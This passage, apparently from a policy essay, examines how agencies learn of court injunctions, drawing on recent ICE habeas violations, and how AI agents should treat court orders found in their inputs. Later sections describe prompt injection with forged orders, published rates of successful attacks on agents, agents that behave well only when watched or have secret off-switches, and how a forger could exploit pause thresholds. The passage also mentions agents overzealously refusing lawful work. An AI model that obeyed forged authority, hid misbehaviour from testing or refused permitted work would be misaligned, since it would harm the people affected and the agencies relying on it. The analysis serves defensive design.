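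Published accuracy figures give only a rough idea of how well extraction would work, because the 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier covered overruled precedents, not the commands in injunctions. The best overall scores on whole opinions and labeled citations were below 80 percent. Extracting a deadline from a two-page order is probably easier than tracing an overruled case through a long opinion, but scores like these would not justify lifting an injunction's restrictions based on a model's record that no one has reviewed.

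A model may be more useful for checking a court's data than for replacing it. Suppose a court publishes 1,000 records, and clerks have made a mistake in 10 of them. A model extracts the same data from each order, and software compares the result with the clerk's record. If the model misreads one order in ten, regardless of whether the clerk was right, the comparison will expose about nine of the 10 mistakes. It will also raise about 99 false alarms where the model misreads orders that the clerks recorded correctly.

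Reviewing 108 records to find nine errors is tedious but feasible, and much cheaper than having a lawyer read all 1,000. The comparison works only if the model doesn't see the clerk's record first, since models in the 2026 test on internet standards often deferred to a faulty record. It will also miss errors that the clerk and the model share. For example, both might record "Oregon borrower" as a borrower with an Oregon address.

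### Responsibility for a mismatch

If the data and the signed text of a federal injunction differ, the text should prevail. Rule 65 requires the order itself to state its terms, and a clerk who fills in a field has no power to change them. An agency that finds a mismatch therefore has to follow the text and ask the court to correct the record.

It is less clear who should bear the consequences of an error in the record before anyone notices it. If the agency's own employee or language model made the record, the agency should be responsible, as it would be if its lawyer had summarized the judgment incorrectly. If the court made the record, the agency has a good defense to criminal contempt, which requires a willful violation. But a judge could still use civil contempt to make the agency repair the harm. Someone who lost a tax refund because of a clerk's typing error may have nobody to sue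 for damages, because American judges are immune from such suits over their judicial acts and court clerks often have the same protection.

Under child-support law, an employer that complies with a withholding notice that is "regular on its face" is not liable to the employee, even if the state entered the wrong amount. The employer must return a notice that is not regular on its face to the sender, according to a copy of the federal form on FormsWorkflow. Protection from liability is fair to a small business that cannot check a judge's figures. A government agency that is a party to the case has a much weaker claim to the same protection, because it has the signed order and lawyers to read it.

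In Brazil, courts are responsible for registering an order and financial institutions for carrying it out, under the rules compiled in ANCORD's *Quadro Comparativo Regulamento Sisbajud* (2021). Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a bank must compensate a debtor if it freezes more than the judge specified or misses the 24-hour deadline to release an excess.

American courts could adopt a similar division of duties for injunctions. A court would have to correct a faulty record as soon as anyone reported the error, and an agency would have to compare the record with the signed text before relying on it to resume a forbidden action. The agency's lawyers would normally make that comparison, since they receive the text first.

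## Relying on the government's own lawyers to report court rulings

Government lawyers are usually the first people in the executive branch to see a new order. An agency could build its software around them, so that a hold begins when they report an injunction and ends when they report that a court has lifted it. The argument against this design has three premises:

1. Agencies usually learn of court orders through government lawyers.
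2. Those lawyers answer to officials whom the orders restrain.
3. A system that hears only from those lawyers can't detect an order they leave out or read too narrowly.

If all three are true, the system needs a source that the executive branch does not control, even if everyone involved is honest. A lawyer may misreport an order to an agency, or not report it at all, because she has too many cases, the agency gave her bad information, the order has more than one plausible reading, or somebody wants to hide it.

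### How an order reaches the agency

Federal law reserves most lawsuits involving the government for Department of Justice lawyers, so they receive the court's electronic notices. Parloff (2026), in *Lessons From the Minnesota Civil Contempt Case*, explains that when a court issues an order to ICE, the Justice Department attorney sends it to ICE's own legal office, which then contacts the detention center.

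Relaying an order through government lawyers takes time even when nobody makes a mistake. In *Blas Sandoval v. Chestnut* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, an order barring ICE from removing or transferring a detainee appeared on the docket at 9:26 a.m. on 23 March. Somebody forwarded it from a shared government mailbox at 11:07 a.m., and after a lawyer reviewed it, it went to ICE at 5:59 p.m., eight and a half hours after docketing. The judge declined to hold officials in contempt and accepted that counsel had acted reasonably, given the unusual number of cases. But that pace is too slow when a deportation flight leaves within the hour, as Melgar-Salmeron's did.

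The agency may bear the legal risk of a delay in learning about an order. In January 2026, ICE moved a detainee, Botir B., to Texas on the day Judge Laura Provinzino of Minnesota barred his transfer. The government said ICE had not known about her order. Lawfare quotes her reply that this was "beside the point", because an order generally takes effect "when filed and docketed". The government had not disclosed what time it moved him, so she couldn't tell whether the move violated her order. An agency must have notice of an injunction to be bound by it, but telling the agency's lawyers is ordinarily enough.

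Most agencies rely on Justice Department lawyers to represent them in court and tell them about rulings. Some independent agencies, however, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, conduct much of their own litigation, and opposing lawyers sometimes write to an agency directly.

### Whom the lawyers answer to

Justice Department lawyers work for the attorney general, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The attorney general is often a party too. Pamela Bondi, then attorney general, was a respondent in Habeas Dockets' *Kumar v. Soto* (2026), a New Jersey detention case. ICE's lawyers work for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE. So the second premise is right about the chain of command.

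Lawyers also have professional duties that their superiors can't cancel. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, include a duty of candor. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a court, and she must correct any important false statement she has already made. A separate rule requires her to keep her client reasonably informed, so a lawyer who hid an injunction from the agency would risk her license. Federal law makes government lawyers follow the ethics rules of the state where they practice.

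These duties do affect behavior. At a contempt hearing in February 2026, a supervisor told Judge Provinzino that his colleague Matthew Isihara had received a case on 12 February. Isihara corrected the date to ten days earlier, although this made his own conduct look worse. But the duty of candor covers only what a lawyer knows. A lawyer who obeys it can still miss an e-mail or rely on agency records without knowing they are wrong.

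### Omissions and narrow readings

An agency can sometimes detect a narrow reading without any outside source. If counsel in the Ohio case tells the benefits agency to stop the terminations but forgets to mention the command to restore payments, a second lawyer can catch the mistake if counsel attached the order. But if counsel never mentions the injunction at all, the agency has no text to check. Numbering counsel's messages would reveal a lost message, but not one that counsel never wrote. So the third premise is true of omissions but only partly true of narrow readings.

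For most public orders, the federal docket already provides a source independent of the government's lawyers, because the courts run it. But it can't replace those lawyers. In the litigation over the flights to El Salvador, a government lawyer heard the judge's spoken order before anything appeared on the docket. Counsel may also be the only people who can open a sealed order, and they know which facts the two sides were disputing when the judge chose the order's wording. These are reasons for the agency to keep counsel's reports and add the docket as a second source.

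### Minnesota

Starting in December 2025, the government sent at least 3,000 immigration officers to Minnesota in what it called Operation Metro Surge. Detainees filed hundreds of habeas petitions. One detainee, Juan T.R., won an order on 14 January requiring the government to give him a bond hearing within seven days or release him. It did neither until Patrick Schiltz, then the chief judge of Minnesota's federal trial court, ordered the acting director of ICE to appear in person and explain.

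ICE then released the man, and Schiltz canceled the hearing. But the appendix to his 28 January order in *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) lists 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. Schiltz warned that "extraordinarily busy judges" had compiled the list in a hurry, and that it undoubtedly contained mistakes and probably left out many violations. For example, one man's case appears twice, and one order is dated 2016.

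Daniel Rosen, the US attorney for Minnesota, disputed the list in an e-mail to Schiltz on 9 February, calling it "far beyond the pale of accuracy". A lawyer in his office had checked the first 12 cases, which Rosen called "a statistically strong sample". One was the duplicate. Rosen wrote that ICE had released the detainee on time in eight of the other 11, and that the government had violated nothing in six of those eight.

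The first twelve cases on a list are not a random sample, particularly when the list is roughly in order of filing. Even a random sample of 11 would be too small. If six of its entries were wrong, the share of wrong entries in the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths. Rosen's own figures also show violations in at least four of the 11 cases: two late releases, a late status report and a missed interim step.

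Schiltz asked every judge to recheck the cases they had submitted, then had his law clerks check the results independently. A second order, also titled *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (2026), gives the result as 97 violated orders in 66 cases. The mistakes "cut both ways", since the recount removed eight cases but raised the number of violated orders by one. Rosen was right that the list contained errors but wrong about their scale. However, the court that made the list also did the recount, and no outsider reviewed it.

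The second order lists 113 more violated orders in 77 other cases. Most of these violations happened after the January list came out. The two counts add up to 210 orders in 143 cases, one more of each than the total in the ACLU's petition about the El Salvador flights.

Schiltz did not blame the attorneys who handled the cases. He wrote that Rosen and his superiors had put them in "an impossible position", and that many had resigned. In September he told the New York Times that "most, if not all, of the noncompliance was due to incompetence", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*.

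The case of Rigoberto Soto Jimenez, which Parloff reconstructs from the hearing transcript, shows how overloading a government lawyer can delay word of a court order. His petition went to Isihara, an Army lawyer on loan who had never practiced in federal court and had received at least 126 such cases in about a month. Isihara filed no answer. On 9 February, Provinzino ordered ICE to release Soto Jimenez in Minnesota by the 13th and return his property. A paralegal sent Isihara the order the next morning. He was supposed to pass it to ICE's legal office but did not do so until 18 February, the day of the contempt hearing.

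Meanwhile Erin Lins, the detainee's lawyer, had emailed the order to a general ICE mailbox in El Paso, Texas. ICE released her client the next day, but in Texas, without his driver's license or a way home. Her message may have prompted the release, though nobody at ICE answered it. ICE software that relied on Isihara would have shown no order for Soto Jimenez until nine days after the judge signed one. A docket alert could have revealed the order the same day it was signed.

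The supervisor at the hearing admitted a "breakdown" and asked for leniency because his staff were overwhelmed. Provinzino fined Isihara $500 a day, starting the next day, and lifted the fine when the documents came back in time. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Says No More Excuses From Trump Lawyers in Migrant Cases* (2026) reports that she cited nine other instances in which government lawyers had used overwhelmed staff as an excuse. The Justice Department has appealed and called her decision "manifestly improper" (Law & Crime, 2026).

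Minnesota was an extreme example of a national problem. Law360's *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift* reports 13,184 active habeas cases involving immigration detainees on 2 February 2026, compared with fewer than 500 filed in all of 2024. Five attorneys each appeared in more than 1,000 of these cases, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Federal judges rebuke Trump ICE detention policy* (2026), and no lawyer can reliably read and forward every order in that many cases.

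### New Jersey's count of its own violations

In New Jersey, the government counted its own violations of court orders. Judge Michael Farbiarz had barred the transfer of a detainee, Baljinder Kumar, but ICE moved him to Texas. On 5 February the judge ordered the US attorney's office to "enumerate each instance" since 5 December in which the government had violated an order by a federal judge in the state. Jordan Fox, a senior Justice Department official who was helping to run the office, filed a sworn declaration on 13 February, which was sealed until the 19th.

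The office had reviewed 547 cases. Press accounts differ slightly on how many violations it admitted. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The DOJ said authorities in N.J. have violated dozens of judicial orders* gives 56, Mediaite's *DOJ Admits to Violating Court Orders in Immigration Cases Over 50 Times* roughly 54, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, summarizing the New York Times, 52.

The largest published category is 17 transfers of detainees whom a judge had ordered ICE to keep in New Jersey. ABA Journal's *DOJ admits to violating dozens of immigration-related court orders in this state* also lists 12 missed deadlines for bond hearings, six missed deadlines for responding to court orders, three late releases and a deportation to Peru. In 10 more cases, government attorneys did not give the other side all the evidence they were required to provide. Fox attributed the transfers to "administrative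 oversight" or delays in communicating orders to ICE, according to Courthouse News.

These figures measure compliance and only partly reflect how accurately counsel reported orders. A missed bond hearing is weak evidence that counsel failed to pass on the order. The transfers are more relevant, but they amount to about 3 percent of the 547 cases, and in some of them ICE may have had the order and overlooked it. The count also leaves out orders that reached ICE late but did no harm because ICE had no plan to move the detainee that day. The true rate of late reports could therefore be lower than 3 percent or much higher. Schiltz's January list is no better a measure, since it gives only case names, numbers and dates.

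Fox's declaration is good evidence that government lawyers sometimes disclose their own failures. She reported dozens of violations that the judge had not asked about individually, including some by her own staff. Above the Law (2026) quotes Farbiarz calling the filing "careful, thorough". The same article, which is openly hostile to the administration, suggests that Fox hoped the district's judges would appoint her permanently, but the judge could check her account whatever her motives.

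But she gave it because a judge had demanded it, ten weeks after the first violation could have occurred. Other judges in the district were less forgiving. Judge Christine O'Hearn wrote that the office's statements could be trusted only under oath, according to News From The States' *Judge excoriates feds after another migrant detention ruled illegal*.

### Bad information from the agency

In early 2025, O.C.G., a gay man from Guatemala, won protection from deportation to that country. About two days later ICE deported him to Mexico, although he had testified that he had been raped there. After he joined a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Massachusetts, Brian Ortega, an ICE official, declared under oath that officers had asked O.C.G. whether he was afraid to return to Mexico and that O.C.G. had said no.

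The government's lawyers repeated this in their briefs. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Emergency Motion* (2025), they told Judge Brian Murphy at a hearing on 28 March that O.C.G. had been given a chance to object. With the facts in dispute, Murphy twice declined to order O.C.G.'s return.

Ortega had not taken part in the deportation. According to the Daily Herald, he had relied on a note in ICE's Alien Removal Module, software that lets staff add comments to a person's record. Murphy ordered the government to produce the officer who had supposedly asked the question. The evening before that officer was due to testify, government lawyers canceled the testimony because ICE could not identify anyone who had asked the question. They filed a correction the next day, 16 May, more than seven weeks after Ortega's declaration.

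Murphy then ordered the government to facilitate O.C.G.'s return (JURIST, *Federal judge finds US wrongfully deported asylum seeker despite protection order*). Within days, officials were arranging a flight, according to Axios (2025).

In this case the false information went from the agency to the court, whereas a report about an order goes from the court to the agency. The case still shows that counsel's account may not be independent of the agency's records. If an AI agent at ICE had found the note in O.C.G.'s file and looked for confirmation, it could have found the same claim in a sworn declaration, a legal brief and a hearing transcript, all of which came from one comment with no identifiable author.

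Other courts have received similar corrections. Government lawyers in New York told Judge Kevin Castel that an ICE memo about arrests at courthouses applied to immigration courts. They later learned from ICE that the memo did not apply to those courts and never had, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Blames ICE for ‘Regrettable Error’ in Immigration Suit*. An ICE lawyer had approved their briefs.

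Bad data can also lead the government to report a violation that didn't happen. In February 2026 the New Jersey office told O'Hearn that ICE had moved a detainee named Singh out of the state nearly 22 hours after her injunction. After she criticized the violation, the office relayed ICE's statement that he had never left, Law & Crime reports. An agency that can't reliably tell where it is holding someone will sometimes misreport its compliance in either direction.

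The duty of candor worked in the O.C.G. and courthouse cases, because the lawyers corrected themselves. A second source of court orders would not have prevented either mistake. Software might have helped by requiring that a note such as "no fear of Mexico" include the name of the officer who asked and the time of the conversation.

### Disputed readings

Sometimes counsel reports an order promptly, but the parties dispute what it means. After a judge in Washington, D.C., issued an injunction on warrantless immigration arrests, the acting director of ICE sent staff a memo interpreting the legal requirement that a person be likely to escape. The plaintiffs argue in ACLU of D.C.'s *Plaintiffs Reply Motion to Enforce Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the memo misreads the law and that ICE is continuing the policy the judge had forbidden. The government argues in *Defendants Opposition to Plaintiffs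 Motion to Enforce Preliminary Injunction* that its arrests comply with the statute and that the injunction merely incorporates the statute's requirements.

An ICE officer who read only the memo would learn the government's position but not that anyone disputed it. The plaintiffs' reading of an order is not necessarily more accurate, though. In another Washington case, a judge had barred the government from sending certain unaccompanied Guatemalan children out of the country. Lawyers for the children accused Customs and Border Protection of violating the injunction. They argued in the National Center for Youth Law's *Plaintiffs Motion for Order to Show Cause* that the order bound the agency as part of the Department of Homeland Security, even though it did not name the agency separately. In July 2026 the judge refused to begin contempt proceedings in *L.G.M.L. v. Mullin* (U.S. District Court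 for the District of Columbia, 2026).

A faster or more independent copy of the order would not settle either argument. The agency's record should show the judge's words next to the government lawyer's interpretation, name that lawyer, and flag any challenge from the other side. Staff could then see that they were relying on one party's view.

### Deliberate concealment

Erez Reuveni, the government lawyer who e-mailed the agencies on the evening of the El Salvador flights, made the most serious allegation in a whistleblower disclosure in June 2025. He said that Emil Bove, then a senior Justice Department official, had told colleagues the day before the planes left that they might have to defy a court order blocking the flights. Bove denied ever advising a department lawyer to violate an order, and Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, called the account false.

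No court has decided who is right. Judge Boasberg wanted hearings at which government lawyers would explain what happened (D.C. Circuit, 2026), but those hearings are still on hold. One analysis in Just Security argues that at least one high-level department official was directly responsible for the violation.

Reuveni's account, even if accurate, is weak evidence that lawyers conceal orders from agencies. He says he tried to tell the agencies about this order, and he alleges that a superior was prepared to disobey. Telling the agencies sooner would not have stopped an official who had already decided to ignore the judge.

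Some evidence also suggests that officials avoid questions about their statements to courts. In 2025 a judge in California ordered Charles Ezell, the acting head of the federal personnel office, to testify about a sworn declaration in which he denied directing mass firings. The government withdrew the declaration instead. Just Security's *Confrontation in Court* (2026) infers that the administration would rather lose a motion than let senior officials testify, but accepts that there may be other explanations.

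Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* counts 90 cases, excluding the recent wave of detention cases, in which judges distrusted the government's information or representations. Judges can distrust careless statements as well as dishonest ones, so the total doesn't measure how often the government lied. The published evidence of overload and bad agency data is therefore much stronger than the evidence of concealment. But successful concealment would leave little evidence, so an agency should not design its software to assume that it never happens.

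### Direct notice and other second sources

The simplest remedy is for the court to notify the agency when it notifies the agency's lawyers. In the *Blas Sandoval* case, ICE would have had the order that morning instead of at 5:59 p.m. CM/ECF can send its notices to extra addresses, but a lawyer usually has to add them, and Isihara never entered an appearance in Soto Jimenez's case. So the court would have to add the agency's address itself when it opened the case.

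A national ICE office staffed day and night could handle the number of messages. Detainees filed more than 5,000 habeas petitions in roughly the first 33 days of 2026, or about 150 a day nationwide, and many cases produce several orders. New Jersey's 547 cases over ten weeks come to about eight a day.

Direct notice can fail because nobody reads the mailbox, as may have happened with Lins's e-mails to El Paso, or because the recipient misreads the order, as did the officer in Lopez Belloza's case, who had it within minutes. Habeas Dockets' *Eastern District of California • 1:26-cv-01148* (2026) records a partial version of direct notice, in which a judge instructed a detainee's lawyer to e-mail the petition and the order to the US attorney's office and file proof. This gets the order to the government's lawyers sooner, but they still have to pass it on to ICE.

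A court can also make the government prove that it has passed an order on. In March 2026 Farbiarz began requiring this in his immigration cases. For each new order barring a transfer, senior officials at both the US attorney's office and ICE must swear that they received it, passed it to the right staff and gave written legal advice about the duty to comply. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Courts warn government officials of contempt consequences for government noncompliance* reports that he acted after finding that the government was violating such orders at a rate of "around three every two weeks".

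A named official then has a personal reason to make sure the order arrives. Without such a record, a judge may not know who was at fault. A Minnesota judge held the government in contempt for releasing a man in Texas, but wrote that he did not know which official was directly responsible, according to Mediaite's *Trump-Appointed Judge Finds DHS in Contempt for Transferring Detainee* (2026).

The drawback of requiring two declarations per case is the extra work. If every judge in New Jersey had required them, an office that was already missing deadlines would have had to produce more than 1,000 in ten weeks for the 547 cases. Software could reduce this work by logging when each person received and opened an order, so the official would only have to check the log and sign.

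Farbiarz also suggested a way to avoid most of these messages. New Jersey's judges bar transfers in almost every detention case as soon as they receive it, so he proposed that the government agree not to move anyone with a pending petition. ICE would then need to know only that a petition existed, and a program could set the hold without waiting for an order. The Maryland court's standing order against removals worked similarly.

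An agency can also learn of rulings from opposing counsel, who have a strong incentive to quickly report those that help their clients. Lins told ICE about the release order a week before the government's lawyer did. The government's lawyer has the same incentive to report a stay that suspends an injunction, so an agency that listens to both sides is less likely to miss either kind of ruling.

Opposing counsel may read an order too broadly, a forger can impersonate a lawyer, and many detainees have no lawyer at all. The software should treat a message from opposing counsel as a reason to check the docket and pause an irreversible action, but not as proof of an order.

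The most complete remedy is a feed run by the courts, which would send each agency every order that binds it, numbered so that the agency could tell if one was missing. India's FASTER system does part of this for jails. A feed would work regardless of a government lawyer's caseload, but it would rely on clerks, who also make mistakes. It would also need a way to withdraw a document. When the government filed its correction in O.C.G.'s case, it accidentally published his full name. The court replaced the file the next afternoon, but a copy remained on CourtListener, the Free Law Project's public site, until the following morning.

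| Remedy | Too many cases | Bad agency data | Disputed reading | Concealment by counsel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice from the court | Avoids the delay in counsel's office | No effect | Supplies the text but not its meaning | Reaches the agency anyway |
| Sworn proof of distribution | Exposes delays but adds work | Little effect | Requires written advice | Adds a risk of perjury charges |
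| Opposing counsel | Helps detainees who have a lawyer | Can dispute the agency's account | Supplies the rival reading | Provides a source with a reason to speak up |
| Court-run feed | Avoids the delay and reveals gaps | No effect | Helps only if the judge specifies the scope | Reaches the agency and leaves a delivery record |

Direct notice from the courts offers the most benefit for the least effort, because the courts already have the software to send it and overload is the best-documented cause of lawyers' reporting failures. An agency could have its own software start a hold when the court's notice arrived, while its lawyers still interpreted what the order covered. If the lawyers later reported that an appeals court had suspended the order, the agency's software would check that court's docket for the stay before lifting the hold.

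The executive still controls the software under all of these remedies. An official determined to ignore an injunction can tell an engineer to delete the hold, no matter who reported the order. The court's delivery record would only prevent him from claiming that nobody had told the agency.

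## What an AI system should do when it cannot be sure

Suppose the benefits agency in the Ohio case uses an AI agent to process terminations and lets it read the office's e-mail. The agent opens a PDF that has a court's name at the top and forbids the agency to cut off Ohio recipients for late forms. An employee with the same PDF might recognize the lawyer who sent it or ask a colleague about it. The agent's language model receives the PDF only as text, in the same form as the procedures manual and spam.

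Developers have good reason to train models to distrust commands that appear in documents. Anyone can write an e-mail or a web page that tells an agent to forward confidential files or pay an invoice, which security researchers call prompt injection. If a model obeyed every command it read, anyone who could send it text could control it. Developers therefore train models to take instructions only from the people who deploy and use them, and a judge is not one of those people. An injunction resembles a prompt injection because both are commands from an outsider, inside a document, that claim authority over the organization that deployed the agent.

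### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 27 October edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by their source. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions (here, the agency's), then the user's, and finally default guidelines. Quoted text, images and the output of software tools have "No Authority", and a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher instruction delegates authority to them. A docket that the agent retrieves with a search tool is tool output, so instructions in it have no authority by default, even though it is the court's own record.

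An agent can still act on an injunction under these rules. Root rules prohibit breaking the law, so the agent can take the PDF as evidence that the terminations are illegal and stop them for that reason, without treating it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In both cases, the agent has to judge for itself whether the document is real.

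An agency can reduce this dependence by delegating authority explicitly. Its instructions could tell the agent to obey every order in a verified register and to start a check whenever any other document looks like an order. The agent would then be following the agency's instructions, and an e-mailed PDF could only trigger a check.

Under the October 2025 edition, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Inaction would comply with the Ohio judge's ban on terminations but breach her order to restore payments.

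OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, a revision on 29 October 2026 reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changed the guidance on side effects. The announcement mentions no change to the status of quoted text, but an agency should compare the editions before assuming there was none. The agency also needs to know which edition its model was trained on.

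Even the right edition of the Model Spec describes a goal that a model may not meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually runs zero to three months ahead of models' current behavior, and that training can accidentally produce different behavior. It also says that a model rarely has information about safeguards outside the conversation. If a lawyer confirmed the Ohio injunction an hour ago, the agent can't take that into account unless someone has recorded the confirmation somewhere the agent checks.

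Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information, and to decide what to do about them using guidance from the people it works for. It warns Claude about unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It also says Claude should be more skeptical of requests to relax its limits than of requests for more caution. A system that applied this last rule to court orders would require less proof for "stop the terminations" than for "the court has lifted the injunction".

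Claude's constitution lists the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh, and it describes evading legal and constitutional limits as a sign of illegitimate power. It has no procedure for verifying a court ruling. It also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so an agency with a specialized version should ask which rules apply.

### Tests of false authority

Published tests suggest that models apply these rankings unreliably. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting instructions from sources of different rank. The models often failed to follow the higher-ranking source, even when the conflict was only about formatting. Claims of authority, expertise or majority support in the text influenced them more than the formal ranking did. This is a risk for an agent that reads its own mail, because a forged court order is a claim of authority.

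Determined attackers do better still. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by giving out data or moving money without permission. Only about one attempt in 30 succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying.

Newer models resist attacks better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded about 1 percent of the time, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec, and it believes the results show real improvement from one model to the next. Both companies were testing their own products. In the 2026 study of internet standards described earlier, all four models deferred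 to an incomplete status record even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

None of these tests used court orders, and most of them measured only whether a model obeyed something it should have ignored. A model that ignored every document would do very well on such a test, even though it would also ignore every genuine injunction. A useful test for agencies would include valid orders, forgeries, drafts and expired orders, and count both how often the model obeys an invalid document and how often it ignores a valid order.

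### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse to break the law even when their employer tells them to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when getting caught would hurt their employer. Unlike a human official, who may fear prosecution or a lawsuit, software has no such fear, so an injunction does little to restrain a henchman, which would still break the law if it could help its employer without risking contempt.

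*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests enforcing it by having Congress fund government AI agents only on the condition that they follow the law. Before deploying the agents, the government would have to prove with a specified test that they meet this condition. The test would need to catch an agent that behaves well only when observed, or one whose legal limits can be switched off with a secret phrase.

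Under the proposal, the agent must decide whether to refuse an instruction and whether an action it is considering "runs an undue risk of violating the law". It should consult human lawyers in some cases, but consulting them on every legal question would make it too slow to be useful. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the models of the time were not ready for this. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. Later models have scored higher on these tests.

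The article describes two ways for an agent to handle legal doubt. If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. If it predicts how a court would rule, its decisions stay close to those of real judges, though many rules that bind the executive are never tested in court. The agent would also have to exclude improper influences from its prediction, such as the chance of bribing a judge.

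An agent should not use predictions to decide whether to obey a clear order. Under *Walker*, a party has to obey an injunction until a court lifts it, so the agent cannot resume the terminations while the Ohio injunction is in force, even if it correctly predicts that an appeals court will vacate it. The agent can still use predictions to interpret an unclear order.

In August 2025 more than 40 scholars met in Cambridge, England, to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted agents to explain their legal conclusions as well as predict rulings. One method maps which rule or fact supports each step of an argument. An agency could use such a map to find the kind of error that sent Lopez Belloza to Honduras.

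Participants also worried about too much obedience. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and software that enforced every rule could give some rules more force than legislators intended. This worry is weaker for injunctions, because a judge writes each one for a particular dispute, expects the parties to comply in full and can change it if it proves too strict. But an agent can also be too quick to conclude that an order applies, and refuse lawful work the judge never meant to stop.

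The workshop offers some help with vague wording, such as the "reasonable notice" in the Oregon loan order. In one study described by O'Keefe and colleagues, language models judged whether people had acted reasonably much as human jurors did. An agent might therefore be able to flag two hours' notice as unreasonable on its own. It still couldn't know what this judge would accept, but the agency's lawyers can ask her.

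Neither project explains how an agent would learn that a judge signed an order this morning. In the article, agents would follow changes in the law with search tools, which work better for statutes and published opinions than for minute orders or sealed injunctions. The article's ten closing research questions cover matters such as which laws to include and how strictly to enforce them, but not how to find a particular order. The workshop proceedings don't address the problem either. A law-following agent that never received the Ohio injunction would continue the terminations, and its records would show nothing wrong.

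### A rule for pausing

An agent that does receive a doubtful order needs a rule for acting before the doubt is resolved. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance that the Ohio PDF is authentic. If the PDF is authentic, the agent estimates a 90 percent chance that the injunction is still in force, and if it is in force, an 80 percent chance that it covers the termination at hand. The chance that the injunction forbids this termination is then:

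0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

Call this chance *p*. If the agent goes ahead and the order does apply, the agency violates it, at a cost *V*. If the agent pauses and the order doesn't apply, the agency has delayed a lawful action, at a cost *D*. The expected cost of going ahead is *pV*, and the expected cost of pausing is (1 − *p*)*D*. Pausing is cheaper when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

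*p* > *D* / (*D* + *V*)

If a wrongful termination does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, pausing does less expected harm whenever the probability that the termination is wrongful exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. For the Ohio order, that probability is 65 percent. Going ahead would do as much expected harm as 32.5 needless delays, compared with 0.35 for pausing.

The rule also applies when a search finds no order. In the earlier example of 1,000 people facing removal, a database with half of the orders left about a 5 percent chance that a person with no record was protected. That is above the threshold, so the agency should hold those cases until it has a better source. With 95 percent of the orders in the database, the chance was about 0.6 percent, and the agency could go ahead. But a wrongful deportation may do 1,000 times as much harm as a missed flight, in which case the threshold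 would be about 0.1 percent and even the better database would not be enough to clear anyone for boarding.

Officials should judge how bad each outcome would be before a dispute begins, because an agent that made those judgments itself could justify almost anything. The three chances are also hard to estimate, because a model's reported confidence of 90 percent isn't a measurement. An agency could get a better estimate by counting how many of the last 200 orders in the same mailbox turned out to be on the court's docket. For the second chance, it can use the formula for how quickly a check goes out of date.

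Multiplying the three chances slightly understates the risk, because a real order can exist even when the PDF is a fake, as with the altered copy in the Ohio case.

### How a forger could exploit the rule

A 2 percent threshold protects recipients well, but it also makes the terminations easy to stop with a forged order. Suppose the agent gives a clumsy forgery a 3 percent chance of being authentic. If the other two chances stay the same, *p* is 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.2 percent, and the agent pauses. Anyone with an e-mail account could do this repeatedly.

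Ignoring suspicious messages would create the opposite weakness. Suppose someone who wants the Ohio injunction to fail sends the agency 99 fake orders for every genuine one. The agent learns that only 1 percent of the orders in that mailbox are authentic, so *p* falls to about 0.7 percent. The agent then carries out the terminations even when the genuine injunction arrives.

An agent that is unsure should check the order before choosing between a long pause and going ahead. A ten-minute hold while software looks at the court's docket might count as a harm of 0.01 on the same scale. If this check were always accurate, it would be worth making whenever *p* was above 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. It should therefore check nearly every document that looks like an order, however clumsy, and use the 2 percent threshold only if doubt remains afterward.

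A real docket may not list a spoken or sealed order. Suppose it lists 95 percent of the orders that bind the agency, and the agent doesn't find the order it is checking. For the clumsy forgery, *p* falls from 2.2 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the agent can go ahead. For the Ohio PDF, *p* starts at 65 percent and is still about 8 percent after the search, so the agent should keep the hold in place and have somebody call the court.

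A low threshold also makes sense only if pausing does little harm. If a forged order told the agency to stop paying every disabled person in Ohio, obeying it might do as much harm as violating a real one, in which case the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Because the harm of a pause depends on what would stop, it would be a mistake to use one fixed threshold for every order that forbids something.

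### Orders to pay or release

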